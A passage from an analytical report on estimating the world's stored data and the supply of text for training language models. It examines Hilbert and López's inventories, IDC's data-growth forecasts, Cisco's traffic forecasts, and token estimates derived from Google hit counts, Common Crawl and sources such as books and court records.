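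Their figure is therefore an upper limit on what people had stored, but descriptions of it often omit that qualification. Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* described it as the amount of data "stored electronically in 2007". Hilbert and López themselves sometimes write "information stored" when they mean storage capacity.

### Adjusting for compression

Hilbert and López converted every device's capacity into what they call optimally compressed bits instead of adding up the advertised bytes. They wanted to compare 1986 with 2007, and better compression software had made it possible to fit far more into the same space over those years.

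The idea comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon defined one bit of information as the amount that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Data the receiver could have predicted adds no information, and a good compression program removes it. The size of a file after the best possible compression therefore measures the information in it.

Video shows how much this matters. In the second part of their 2012 article, Hilbert and López (2012) take the best compression available in 2007, which shrank video by a factor of 60, as the standard for every year. They then ask what one megabyte of disk space filled with video was worth:

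| Year | Usual compression of video | Value of one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | 1/60 = 0.0167 |
| 1993 | 20 to 1 | 20/60 = 0.33 |
| 2000 | 27 to 1 | 27/60 = 0.45 |
| 2007 | 60 to 1 | 60/60 = 1 |

A disk of fixed size that held only video would thus count as holding 60 times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Other kinds of content gained less. For the internet as a whole, the same bandwidth carried about three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986.

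The researchers chose not to estimate how full disks were, but to make this adjustment they had to assume what mixture of text, sound, images and video the disks held and how well their owners had compressed it. They describe the statistics on both the mixture and the compression as scarce and unreliable. Hilbert's statement to Scientific American that the adjustment "basically converts all data into information" is therefore too strong for storage.

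This unit also makes text an even smaller share of the total. Hilbert and López estimate that the best program compresses English to 1.21 bits per character, or 6.7 bits per word. By that measure, a minute of television, with every visible detail, contains as much information as about 12 million written words. Japan's official census of information flows had counted the same minute as 1,320 words, and Bohn and Short counted it as 153, roughly the number that people speak in a minute. A developer who wants transcripts for training would get the 153 words, or about 190 tokens. Hilbert and López treat the value of information as a separate question and do not suggest that the other 12 million words are worth as much.

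### Copies and unique information

Hilbert and López found that in 2000 the world could store 54 exabytes and communicated 1,150. Berkeley's figures for new information were a few exabytes a year. Hilbert and López describe their own totals, "including copies", as roughly 15 to 300 times larger.

Counting copies changes each medium's share of total storage. Film made up 7.7% of Berkeley's total but 0.64% of Hilbert and López's, because people mostly used it for original recordings. Optical discs made up 0.002% of Berkeley's total but 10.5% of Hilbert and López's, because publishers used them to distribute copies and computer owners used them for backups.

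But copies explain only part of the difference. The 54 exabytes are a stock that includes the space on every tape and disk still in use, full or empty, whatever year it was bought, while Berkeley's figures cover only material added in a single year. The 1,150 exabytes are a flow of broadcasts and messages, but Hilbert and López compared them with Berkeley's total for *storage*. They are 64 times Berkeley's published total for flows, which was 17.9 exabytes. Correcting the telephone figure in that total from bits to bytes raises the factor to more than 400.

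Hilbert and López count copies because, they argue, nobody has a workable definition of unique information, since everything new recombines old parts. A new rock song may use the same three chords as a thousand others, and a new text rearranges existing words. Someone who reorders a playlist may or may not have created anything. They add that if people bother to store or send a copy, it must be useful to somebody.

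Hilbert and López nearly supply the missing definition in the second part of their article. They imagine putting all the world's information on one giant disk and running a compression program that looks for repetition across files as well as within them. If two people had saved the same video, the program would keep one copy and a short instruction to repeat it. What remained would be the world's unique information, and its yearly increase would be the amount of new information. They present this as a thought experiment, since no such program exists and nobody could run it on everything.

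Developers of language models do something similar for text on a smaller scale. In deduplication, a program searches a dataset for passages that match exactly or nearly and keeps one of each. Writers all use the same words, but rarely in the same order for long. At 6.7 bits per word, a run of 12 words carries about 80 bits. Apart from stock phrases, an accidental match of that length is very unlikely even across the entire web, so long matches are nearly always the result of copying.

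Deduplication therefore supplies a working definition, but it depends on choices about how long a matching passage must be, how close the match must be and which collection to search. Different choices give different totals. The definition is good enough for estimating how much text a model can process before the wording repeats, provided that the forecaster states these choices.

Text that survives deduplication does not necessarily contain new knowledge. Two reports of the same football match, written in different words, would both survive, and so would a translation. Measuring the compressed size of all the data would handle the football reports better, but random digits can't be compressed, so a terabyte of them would count as a terabyte of unique information even though a model would learn nothing from it.

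Deduplication also requires having the text, whereas estimates of the whole web start from a count of pages. A forecaster can measure the share of duplicates in a sample, but this will understate the share across the whole web. Suppose every page on the web had exactly one copy elsewhere. In a random 1% of pages, only about one page in a hundred would have its copy in the sample too, so the sample would look almost free of duplicates even though half the web was redundant.

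### Different questions and plain mistakes

Hilbert and López conclude that the inventories are "equally valid in an academic sense", as long as researchers justify their choices and disclose their sources. They say the results differ because researchers ask different questions or have different data available. That is true of the four internet users, for whom 10, 0.5 and 0.3 megabits a second are all correct. But totals can also differ because someone made a mistake, which this explanation leaves out.

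One way to tell these apart is to split each total into the amount of activity counted and the bytes allowed for each hour of it. A difference in definition should show up mainly in the hours. If the bytes per hour disagree, the studies must have made different assumptions about quality or compression, or one of them is wrong. Berkeley's American figures and those of Bohn and Short allow this check for two media:

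| | Hours counted | Bytes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Television, Berkeley, 2002 | 3.6 million broadcast | 1.3 to 2.25 gigabytes |
| Television, Bohn and Short, 2008 | 520 billion watched | 2.3 gigabytes |
| Telephone, Berkeley, 2001 (fixed lines) | 40 billion of conversation | 230 megabytes |
| Telephone, Bohn and Short, 2008 (all calls) | 79 billion of listening or talking | 17 megabytes |

The two studies' totals for television differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but neither is wrong. Both use about the same number of bytes per hour of television. The totals differ because Berkeley counted each program once, while Bohn and Short counted it once for every viewer.

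For telephone calls, the Berkeley study counted about half as many hours but nearly seven times as many bytes. This gap can't be explained by how new or consumed information is defined. Compression accounts for a little of it, since mobile networks compress speech heavily. The rest, a factor of eight, arose because Lyman and Varian confused bits with bytes.

Hilbert and López mistook the result of that error for a difference in approach. They attribute Berkeley's finding that calls made up 97% of new information flows to its focus on unique content, and they contrast its ratio of flows to storage, about 3.5 to 1, with their own 21 to 1. The focus on unique content explains why calls were the largest flow, since they still make up 78% of the corrected total, but the ratio is above 1 only because of the error.

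Smaller errors in the later studies are also easy to mistake for differences of method. The summary of Bohn and Short's article gives 1,080 trillion words for 2008, but its table gives 10,845 trillion. Multiplying 100,500 words a day by 295 million people over a year confirms the table. The article also dates its figure of 7.4 hours of media a day to 1960 in one place and 1980 in another, so daily hours grew by either 1% or 1.7% a year, depending on which date is right.

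Such checks are possible only when researchers publish their inputs. Bohn and Short's total for American homes was about 12 times what the market research company IDC had estimated for the entire world. They suggested several possible reasons, including video games and analog television, but could not settle on one because IDC had not explained its definitions and methods in enough detail.

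## Industry forecasts of data growth and how they fared

The most widely quoted figures for the world's data come from IDC, the market research company whose total Bohn and Short could not reconcile with their own. IDC has published yearly estimates since 2007, first as the Digital Universe and now as the Global DataSphere, and it usually adds a forecast. Its figures rise from 161 exabytes for 2006 to about 218 zettabytes for 2025, a roughly 1,350-fold increase, or 46% a year. Almost none of the data IDC counts is text, so this growth does not rule out a shortage of training text.

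Companies that sell data storage paid for many of the reports. EMC, which had also funded the first Berkeley study, sponsored the early editions. Seagate, which makes hard disks, sponsored IDC's *Data Age 2025* (2017) and its 2018 update.

### From devices to zettabytes

For the first edition, Gantz, Reinsel and colleagues (2007), in *The Expanding Digital Universe*, built up the total in four steps:

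1. Estimate how many devices are in use, in 49 classes of devices and applications such as cameras, phones and email.
2. Estimate how many photos, calls, minutes of video and other items they produce in a year.
3. Convert these items to megabytes, using assumptions about resolution and compression.
4. Estimate how many times each item is copied, and add the copies.

People took about 250 billion digital photos in 2006. At a megabyte each, the originals come to a quarter of an exabyte, less than 0.2% of the total. Video and copies account for far more. Gantz and colleagues estimated that copies made up three-quarters of the total. They counted a television program once when it was made, and counted its broadcasts as copies only if people watched them on digital sets.

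A household that replaced an analog television with a digital one added to the digital universe even if it watched the same programs as before, and so did someone who switched from film to a digital camera. Gantz and colleagues named these conversions as a main cause of the 57% yearly growth they forecast, so part of that growth was material moving from analog formats, which they did not count, to digital ones.

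The number of copies is hard to estimate. Gantz and colleagues did not know how many phone calls people recorded, so they assumed that nobody recorded ordinary calls. The next edition, *The Diverse and Exploding Digital Universe* (Gantz, Chute and colleagues, 2008), traced a 1.1-megabyte email, nearly all of it an attachment, sent to four coworkers. Mail servers and backup systems copy the email until it takes up about 30 times its original space.

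IDC has also widened what it counts. *The Digital Universe Decade* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2010) included about 14 classes added since 2007, among them smart meters, household appliances and pachinko machines. *The Digital Universe in 2020* (Gantz and Reinsel, 2012) defined the total as data "created, replicated, and consumed". *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018) covered more than 70 categories of device. Datanami pointed out in *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* that IDC's approach can count a popular picture a million times.

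Outsiders can check little of this. Gantz and colleagues published only broad categories in 2007, partly "to protect the investment of the clients" who had paid for the underlying research. IDC now charges $7,500 for the nine-page document that defines its categories.

### Forecasts and later figures

IDC's forecasts can at least be compared with the figures it later gave for the same years. The source for the 2009 edition is press coverage, Network Computing's *Digital Information Growth Outpaces Projections*, and the source for the 2014 edition is a company announcement, EMC's *Digital Universe Invaded By Sensors* (2014). The figure for 2020 is from IDC's 2021 press release, *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate*. The figure for 2025 is from Larini's *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, slides that IDC's chief executive presented in April 2026. The slides give 6.9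 petabytes a second, which comes to 218 zettabytes over a year.

| Forecast made | Target year | Forecast, in zettabytes | IDC's later figure | Later figure higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007, Gantz and colleagues | 2007 | 0.255 | 0.281 | 10% |
| March 2007, Gantz and colleagues | 2010 | 0.988 | 1.227 | 24% |
| March 2008, Gantz and colleagues | 2011 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0% |
| 2009, Network Computing | 2012 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 15% |
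| May 2010, Gantz and Reinsel | 2020 | 35 | 64.2 | 83% |
| December 2012, Gantz and Reinsel | 2020 | 40 | 64.2 | 61% |
| April 2014, EMC | 2020 | 44 | 64.2 | 46% |
| May 2020, IDC | 2020 | 59 | 64.2 | 9% |
| 2017, IDC | 2025 | 163 | 218 | 34% |
| November 2018, Reinsel and colleagues | 2025 | 175 | 218 | 25% |
| March 2021, IDC | 2025 | 181 | 218 | 20% |

(The 2009 forecast was for five times the 2008 total of 487 exabytes, and the 2021 forecast was for growth of 23% a year.)

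None of the forecasts was too high by this comparison. But the later figures are also estimates, and some were published before the year they describe had ended. Larini's figure for 2025 comes from a forecast that IDC (2025) published in May of that year. The 1.8 zettabytes for 2011, from EMC's *World's Data More Than Doubling Every Two Years* (2011), was also a forecast, made when the year was only half over. The table therefore shows how much IDC revised its estimates, not how accurate they were.

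### Wrong forecasts and moving definitions

It is fairly clear that the forecast for 2007 missed because its starting figure for 2006 was too low. In 2008 Gantz and colleagues raised their figures for both years by about 10%, partly because camera and television sales had beaten expectations and partly because they had a better method for estimating copies. On the new figures, growth between the two years was about 59%, almost exactly the 58% they had forecast.

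That correction to the starting level also explains about 10 of the 24 percentage points by which the forecast for 2010 fell short. Faster growth and newly added devices account for the rest, but Gantz and Reinsel do not say how much each contributed.

The forecasts for 2020 are much harder to judge. The 2010 forecast assumed growth of 41% a year from 0.8 zettabytes in 2009, while reaching the 64.2 zettabytes that IDC reported for 2020 took 49%. Over eleven years, that difference made the reported total 83% higher than the forecast. But IDC also expanded its list of devices and added consumption to its definition during that time. In the 2021 release that gave the 64.2 figure, IDC said it had revised its assumptions "to better reflect reality", and that the pandemic had raised the total because people were working and entertaining themselves at home. Unless the older years are recalculated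 on the new basis, nobody outside IDC can say how much of the 83% was a forecasting error.

The same problem affects the best-known forecast in the series, 175 zettabytes in 2025. Reinsel and colleagues expected connected devices such as sensors and cameras to create more than 90 of those zettabytes. If those were original readings and pictures, more than half of the data in the forecast would have been original. Larini puts the original share at one-tenth of the 2025 total of 218 zettabytes, or about 22 zettabytes. Either the devices produced far less than IDC expected or "create" meant something different in 2018, and in both cases the two totals are made up of different things. The forecast was within 25% of the 2025 total but seems to have been much less accurate about what that total would contain.

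The forecast increase from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025 is 27% a year. Datanami misreported it as 61% a year, which would have led to more than 900 zettabytes by 2025.

### What a storage company gains

A sponsor that sells storage would presumably prefer large forecasts, but IDC's forecasts turned out to be lower than its own later figures. This is only weak evidence against bias, because a generous assumption about how often data is copied would raise both the forecasts and the later figures.

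Sponsorship is more likely to have affected what IDC counted and emphasized. In 2007 Gantz and colleagues announced that the information created that year, 255 exabytes, would exceed the available storage, 246 exabytes, for the first time. Three years later Gantz and Reinsel put the shortfall at 35% and expected it to pass 60%. But both reports acknowledge that much of the data consists of broadcasts and phone calls that nobody intends to keep, so the gap is a poor guide to how much storage anyone needs to buy.

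The Register's *Digital Universe adds sextillions to hit 487 billion gigs* (2009), a commentary on that year's edition, predicted that IDC's advice would "somehow" involve buying EMC products. It also joked that Data Domain, which sold deduplication software, was commissioning a rival study in which the digital universe would shrink by up to 70%. That figure is close to IDC's own estimate, since Gantz and Reinsel put copies at nearly 75%. A sponsor with a different product could have used the same research to publicize a much smaller number.

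*Betteridge's Law Violation* (DSHR, 2018) quotes Seagate marketing that endorses an IDC estimate that about 13 of the 44 zettabytes expected in 2020 would be critical and should be stored. According to IDC's 2021 release, people kept less than 2% of 2020's 64.2 zettabytes into 2021, or under 1.3 zettabytes. The world's total storage capacity was 6.7 zettabytes, about half of what the estimate implied would be needed for 2020's data alone.

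### Traffic "doubling every 100 days"

A much less accurate growth figure had circulated before IDC began its series. In the late 1990s, executives at UUNet, an internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a rate of more than twelvefold a year. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), and it spread through the telecoms industry and the press.

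The claim had been roughly true for a short time, when web browsers first brought the general public online. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, collected what traffic records they could find for *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). The government-funded network that had been the main American backbone carried about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Two years later, they estimated, American backbones carried about 1,500. These figures imply that traffic doubled about every 112 days, but the first leaves out smaller commercial networks and so exaggerates the growth.

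By the end of 1997 traffic had reached only 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes a month. It was again doubling about once a year, as in the early 1990s, and growth stayed near that rate. Odlyzko later estimated that traffic at the end of 2000 was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, 13 to 23 times the level four years earlier. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by about 25,000 over the same four years.

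Few people could check the claim, because the government had closed its backbone in 1995 and the private carriers that took over published little. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for traffic that did not arrive, and much of the cable lay unused for years. Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. (The growth claim was only one of the causes. WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud.)

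### Cisco's forecasts

Cisco, which sells the equipment that directs internet traffic, had as much reason as EMC or Seagate to want big numbers. Its forecasts, the Visual Networking Index, nevertheless held up well. Cisco estimated the number of users, the time they would spend on each activity and the data each activity would need. These are some of its forecasts for worldwide traffic, in exabytes a month, with the figures it later gave for the same years:

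| Forecast made | Target year | Forecast | Cisco's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2012 | 44 | 43.6 |
| 2011 | 2015 | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| 2012 | 2016 | 110 | 96 |
| 2013 | 2017 | 121 | 122 |

The largest miss is 13%, and the forecasts for 2015 and 2016 were too high. The later figures are again the company's own estimates, but here an outside measurement also exists. Labovitz and colleagues, in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (2010), collected data from 110 network operators and found that traffic between networks grew by 44.5% a year from 2007 to 2009. In 2008, Cisco had forecast growth of 46% a year up to 2012.

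Cisco had an easier task than IDC because it forecast four or five years ahead instead of ten. Network operators can also measure the traffic that Cisco forecast, but nobody can measure all the data that the world's devices create, which IDC tried to forecast.

### How little of it is text

Even an accurate forecast of traffic or of IDC's total would be very little help in estimating the supply of text, because most of the data disappears almost at once. Only 2% of the data from 2020 was retained. According to EMC's 2011 announcement, a gigabyte of stored content can generate a petabyte or more of transient data, such as television signals that nobody records.

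Most of the data is also copied. The share that is original fell from a quarter in Gantz and colleagues' first report to a tenth in IDC's release of May 2020, and Larini gives a tenth for the latest data. David Reinsel, who led the research, said in the IDC release that growth came more from the data people consume and analyze than from what they create. If these shares are right, original data grew by about 39% a year from 2006 to 2025, compared with 46% for all data. But original data includes surveillance footage and sensor readings, so 39% is no better as an estimate of how fast writing grew.

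Gantz and colleagues noted in 2007 that a good typist would need more than a day and a half to type a megabyte of text. That is about 90 words a minute nonstop, and it yields 250,000 tokens. A digital camera produced as many bytes in a single photo.

Even the parts of the total that sound like text are mostly something else. Gantz and colleagues estimated that personal email, excluding spam, came to 6 exabytes in 2006. At four bytes per token, that would be 1.5 million trillion tokens, or 2,400 times Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the unique email that people now write in a year. The difference is mostly attachments and copies. Larini's slides equate the 17.1 petabytes a second that IDC expects in 2029 with more than 17 billion books, which is correct for file size but misleading about the contents.

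Like the Berkeley totals, all these figures can grow without anyone writing more, for instance when people stream more video. The amount people write depends on how many people there are and how much time they spend writing. Traffic growth is at most an upper bound on the growth of the web, and only if the web's share of traffic has not risen.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the text ever uploaded to the internet amounts to about 3,100 trillion tokens, which would take up 12 petabytes. At IDC's rate for 2025, the world generates that much data in less than two seconds. If people had uploaded twice as much text in 2025 as in 2024, the extra text would have raised IDC's total by less than one part in 100 million.

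## Estimating how much text exists

Most forecasters estimate the supply of text by multiplying the number of web pages by the average amount of text on each. Others work from the number of people online and how much they write, or add up separate figures for books, papers and other sources. The estimates range from about 100 trillion tokens to more than 3,000 trillion, partly because the methods cover different text.

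Even the number of web pages has no definite value. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) calls the web "not an enumerable population". *Index size and estimation*, part of a Stanford NLP textbook, gives the example of a Yahoo address that returned a valid page whatever a visitor typed after the slash, so one site could generate endless pages. Such pages contain almost no new text, and search engines try to leave them out. Any page count therefore depends on which pages a search engine or archive keeps.

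### Estimating an index from word counts

Google does not publish the size of its index, but for years it showed roughly how many pages matched each search. van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, used these hit counts to estimate the total. They took 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a hand-edited web directory, and counted how many contained each of 28 words, from very common to very rare. "The" appeared on 359,419 of the pages, or 67.61%. If Google reports 14.1 billion pages with "the", and the word is equally common in Google's index, then the index contains:

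14.1 billion ÷ 0.6761 = 20.9 billion pages

The figure of 14.1 billion hits comes from de Kunder's *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (2025), a website with daily estimates. The site's estimate is 23.6 billion, which comes from adding 67.61% to the hits instead of dividing them by 0.6761.

The researchers repeated the calculation for the other words and took the average. "Basketball" appeared on one page in 103, so each hit represents 103 pages. "Illini", the name of the University of Illinois sports teams, appeared on only 86 pages in the sample, so each hit represents about 6,200 pages. The average gives both words the same weight as "the", although ten more sample pages with "illini" would have lowered its estimate by a tenth.

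On collections of known size, the method was off by 1.3% for other DMOZ pages, 3.6% for the English Wikipedia and 7% for Reuters news stories, but it overestimated the size of a collection of New York Times articles by 126%. The small error for Wikipedia was partly luck, because overestimates from common words offset underestimates from rare words.

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran the method every day from March 2006 to January 2015 and found no steady growth. Their estimates for Google peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011, fell to 1.96 billion on one day in November 2014 and were back at 45.7 billion six weeks later. The estimates from different words rose and fell together, and 20 of the 24 changes Google announced to its systems coincided with a jump or a drop. The researchers concluded that the index itself was changing size. But Google is unlikely to have removed 95% of its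 pages and restored them within weeks, so at least some of the swings probably came from how it calculated hit counts.

Search engine hit counts are themselves estimates. For each word, a search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it, with the most promising pages first. It usually stops reading once it has found enough good results, then guesses how many matches remain. Pandurang Nayak, a senior Google search engineer, described this design in the US government's antitrust case against the company, testifying that Google cannot read the lists to the end because it would take too long (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

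### From 250 billion pages to 510 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues used the same method for their forecast, with 100 words and a different sample of pages, a dataset called RefinedWeb. Their median estimate for Google's index was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

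The published median is 510 trillion tokens, with an interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that draws each input at random from its range. The median is probably higher than the central values alone would give because some ranges are lopsided. Bytes per token, for example, range from 2 to 5 around a central value of 4, and fewer bytes per token means more tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages. With the other inputs at their central values, 1,200 billion pages would contain 2,100 trillion tokens, the top of the interval.

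The interval for pages shows how much the estimates from the 100 words varied. An error that affected every word equally would not widen it, and the daily estimates for 2006 to 2015 suggest that such errors can be large. Villalobos and colleagues found one when the ordinary Google search page showed about half as many hits for the same words as Google's interface for programmers, which they had used for their estimate. Nobody outside Google knows which count is more accurate. With the lower counts, the index would have about 125 billion pages and 220 trillion tokens.

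That twofold gap does not fully explain why their estimate is five times the earlier peak of 49.4 billion. The index may have grown since 2011, but de Kunder's site doesn't show whether it did. The site estimated that the whole indexed web had only 3.98 billion pages on January 15, 2025, but it lost access to Google's counts that day, so the figure may exclude Google. Its estimate for Dutch pages on the same day was 2.04 billion, which is implausibly about half of that total.

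Using RefinedWeb creates a problem in the other direction, because it contains only English pages. "The" appears on nearly every English page, so dividing its hits by its frequency in RefinedWeb gives roughly the number of English pages in the index. Villalobos and colleagues describe no correction for this. A correction would require knowing how much of the web is in English, and the estimates they cite disagree. The share is about 45% in Common Crawl but 20% according to an observatory that tracks languages online. If 250 billion is the number of English pages, the whole index would have about 560 billion pages at a 45% share and 1,250 billion at 20%. These are upper limits, since some of the 100 words also appear on pages in other languages. Villalobos and colleagues considered both shares but calculated only that moving from 45% to 20% would raise their total by a factor of 2.25.

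The best check on the page count comes from Google's antitrust trial. A Justice Department lawyer suggested to Google's Pandu Nayak that the company's index had about 400 billion documents in 2020, and Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." This is weak confirmation, and "documents" may include PDFs and other files. But the lawyer presumably got the number from Google's own records, not from hit counts. Nayak also testified that the index had shrunk for a time and that making it bigger could fill it with junk. If Google sets the size of its index by weighing cost against quality, that size is a poor guide to how much text exists outside it.

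The choice of page count changes the result by a factor of 25, even with the same 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token throughout:

| Pages | Where the number comes from | Tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | Highest estimate by van den Bosch and colleagues | 86 |
| 125 billion | Villalobos and colleagues, with hits from the search page | 220 |
| 250 billion | Villalobos and colleagues, as published | 440 |
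| 400 billion | Put to Nayak in court, for 2020 | 700 |
| 560 billion | As published, corrected for a 45% English share | 970 |
| 1,250 billion | As published, corrected for a 20% English share | 2,200 |

Two of the errors may roughly cancel, because halving the hits and then correcting for a 45% English share gives about 280 billion pages, close to the published figure.

### Estimating size from overlap

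An older method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked animals appear in the next. Suppose two independent searches of the web each find 1,000 pages, and 500 pages are in both. The second search found half of the pages the first found, so it presumably found half of all pages, and the total is about 2,000.

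In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used overlaps between search engines in this way and estimated that the web had 320 million pages. Two statisticians who reanalyzed the data got 788 million. The first figure was too low because search engines tend to find the same popular pages. This makes the overlap larger than it would be between independent samples, and a larger overlap implies a smaller web.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) estimates what fraction of pages a crawl captures, using only one crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds). It compares 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021. Two crawls share fewer pages the further apart they are, because old pages disappear. The paper models the shared fraction as c × α^t, where c is the fraction of all pages that one crawl captures,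 α is the fraction of pages that survive a year and t is the number of years between crawls. It finds that c was 0.46 and α was 0.73, so crawls a year apart should share about 34% of their pages. Each crawl stopped at about 100 million records, so the crawlable sites would have about 220 million.

The model assumes that every page is equally likely to be in a crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) found that this assumption failed for both the German crawls and Common Crawl. A core of well-linked pages appears in every crawl, while other pages appear only occasionally. Suppose there are 1,000 pages, and a crawler always fetches the same 100 and a random fifth of the other 900. Each crawl has 280 pages, or 28% of the total, but two crawls at the same moment would share about 136 pages, or 49% of each crawl. The formula would then put the total at about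 580 pages instead of 1,000. The German sites therefore probably have more than 220 million pages, though the example does not show how many more.

### What Common Crawl holds and misses

Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it has saved, so researchers can count them directly. But it captures many pages more than once. In 2023 Nagel, one of its engineers, reported 240 billion captures but only 70 billion distinct addresses in a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*. Villalobos and colleagues used 75 billion addresses in 2024, which at 7,000 bytes each come to 131 trillion tokens. Their published estimate is 130 trillion, with an interval of 100 to 260 trillion. They also describe the archive as having over 250 billion pages, but that figure counts captures. It happens to match their estimate for Google's index, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that Common Crawl had saved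 everything Google had indexed.

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in that month's crawl, 0.7 billion of them at addresses Common Crawl had never visited. The October 2025 crawl had 2.61 billion pages, also with about 0.7 billion at new addresses (Common Crawl, 2025). If every month since early 2024 added 0.7 billion new addresses, the archive would now have pages from about 95 billion addresses, containing about 165 trillion tokens.

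The August crawl also provides a rough check on average page length. Its extracted text takes up 5.84 tebibytes after compression, or 3,000 bytes per page. Compression typically shrinks text to between a third and two-fifths of its original size, so the average page had about 7,500 to 9,000 bytes of text. Villalobos and colleagues found an average of 8,200 bytes for 2021 and used 7,000 as an average over several years.

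Common Crawl says it tries to make each monthly crawl a representative sample. It limits how many pages it takes from each host (roughly, each website) and gives priority to hosts that are well connected to the rest of the web, so it fetches only part of a very large site and may never reach an obscure one. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the archive was a fair sample of Google's index, because search engines choose pages in a similar way. This assumption affects their calculation mainly through the average page length. If the pages that Common Crawl skips are mostly short product listings, for example, 7,000 bytes per page is too high for the index as a whole.

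Common Crawl misses many sites entirely. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compared its crawls from July to September 2026 with national registers of domain names. The crawls included 13.4% of registered domains in Germany, 18.3% in Hungary and 23.7% in Slovakia. The figure for Poland was 31.0%, but it included domains added from older crawls and other sources. Many registered domains have no working website or almost no text, so Common Crawl's share of the text is probably much higher than its share of domains.

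*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared how fully a 2024 crawl covered each of 5.7 million hosts with the share of high-quality text on that host, as judged by an automatic filter. The correlation was close to zero (−0.08), so the pages the crawl missed are not obviously worse than those it collected. The study estimated that about 58 million high-quality pages remained uncrawled. At 7,000 bytes each, they would add only 0.1 trillion tokens, so any large reserve of missing text must be on sites the crawl did not visit or in formats it did not read.

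Common Crawl also contains pages that are missing from the indexed web, although Villalobos and colleagues treat it as a part of the indexed web. The archive keeps pages after they go offline, while search engines eventually drop them. If other websites lose pages as fast as those of the German universities, which lost 27% a year, much of the older material in Common Crawl is no longer in any search index. A developer with both collections would have more text than the index alone contains.

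### Counting writers instead of pages

Villalobos and colleagues based their total for all uploaded text on the number of people online. They assumed that the average user had written the same amount every year, so they scaled their 2024 estimate of 180 to 500 trillion tokens by the number of users in each earlier year and added up the results. To calculate the number of users, they multiplied world population by an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% in 2016. By that formula, all internet use up to 2024 equals a little under 12 years of use at the 2024 level. Multiplying this by about 265 trillion tokens for 2024 gives their total of 3,100 trillion, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

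The total depends heavily on the assumption that each person's output has been constant. The main evidence is that tweets per user stayed roughly level and that platforms such as Wikipedia showed a similar pattern. If each person's output had instead grown by 5% a year, the same 265 trillion in 2024 would imply a total of about 2,100 trillion. The calculation also doesn't subtract deleted text, so it estimates everything people have ever uploaded, which is more than what exists now.

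The figure for 2024 is harder to defend. Villalobos and colleagues cite their data on individual platforms but do not show how they used it to calculate the range of 180 to 500 trillion. Their yearly figures for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit total only about 12 trillion. Adding their 165 trillion for Meta's messaging apps brings the sum to 177 trillion, just below the lower end of the range. If that is where the lower end came from, over 90% of it is private chat, and it is too low because they made a mistake in converting words to tokens.

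Another estimate of the text on the whole web divides a single platform's text by that platform's share of web traffic. This gave 3,000 trillion tokens using Facebook and 140 trillion using Reddit. Reddit was included as a check because its posts are public, but the arithmetic for it is wrong. The estimate uses 60,000 posts a day of 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments a day of 21 tokens each, which makes about 5 billion tokens a year, not the reported 75 billion. With the corrected figure, the method would put all the text on the web at about 8 trillion tokens, which is impossible because Common Crawl alone contains far more. Either the daily counts are much too low or a site's share of visits is a poor measure of its share of text.

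### Books, papers and court records

In 2024 the blog Educating Silicon estimated how much text exists in the world, source by source. The figure for books starts from Google's 2010 estimate of 130 million distinct titles and allows for up to 4 million new ones a year, including self-published books, to reach 180 million. At 90,000 words each, all the books ever published would total 16 trillion words, or 21 trillion tokens.

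The blog also gives 11 trillion tokens for posts on Twitter and 38 trillion for posts on Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. Its other figures for public text outside ordinary web pages include these:

| Source | Calculation | Tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 180 million titles × 90,000 words | 21 |
| YouTube speech, transcribed | A quarter of 14.7 billion videos, about 10 minutes each | 7 |
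| TikTok speech, transcribed | 18% of 250 billion videos, 35 to 40 seconds each | 4.9 |
| US federal court records | Over 1 billion documents × 9.1 pages × 200 words | 2.7 |
| Academic articles | 180 million articles × 4,500 words | 1 |
| Public computer code | Direct count of a large collection | 0.8 |
| Patents | About 20 million grants and applications, less overlap | 0.2 |

The sources in the table total about 38 trillion tokens, 7% of Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the indexed web. Federal court records contain more than twice as much text as all academic articles. However, much of that text is boilerplate, and downloading all the records at 10 cents a page would cost about $1 billion.

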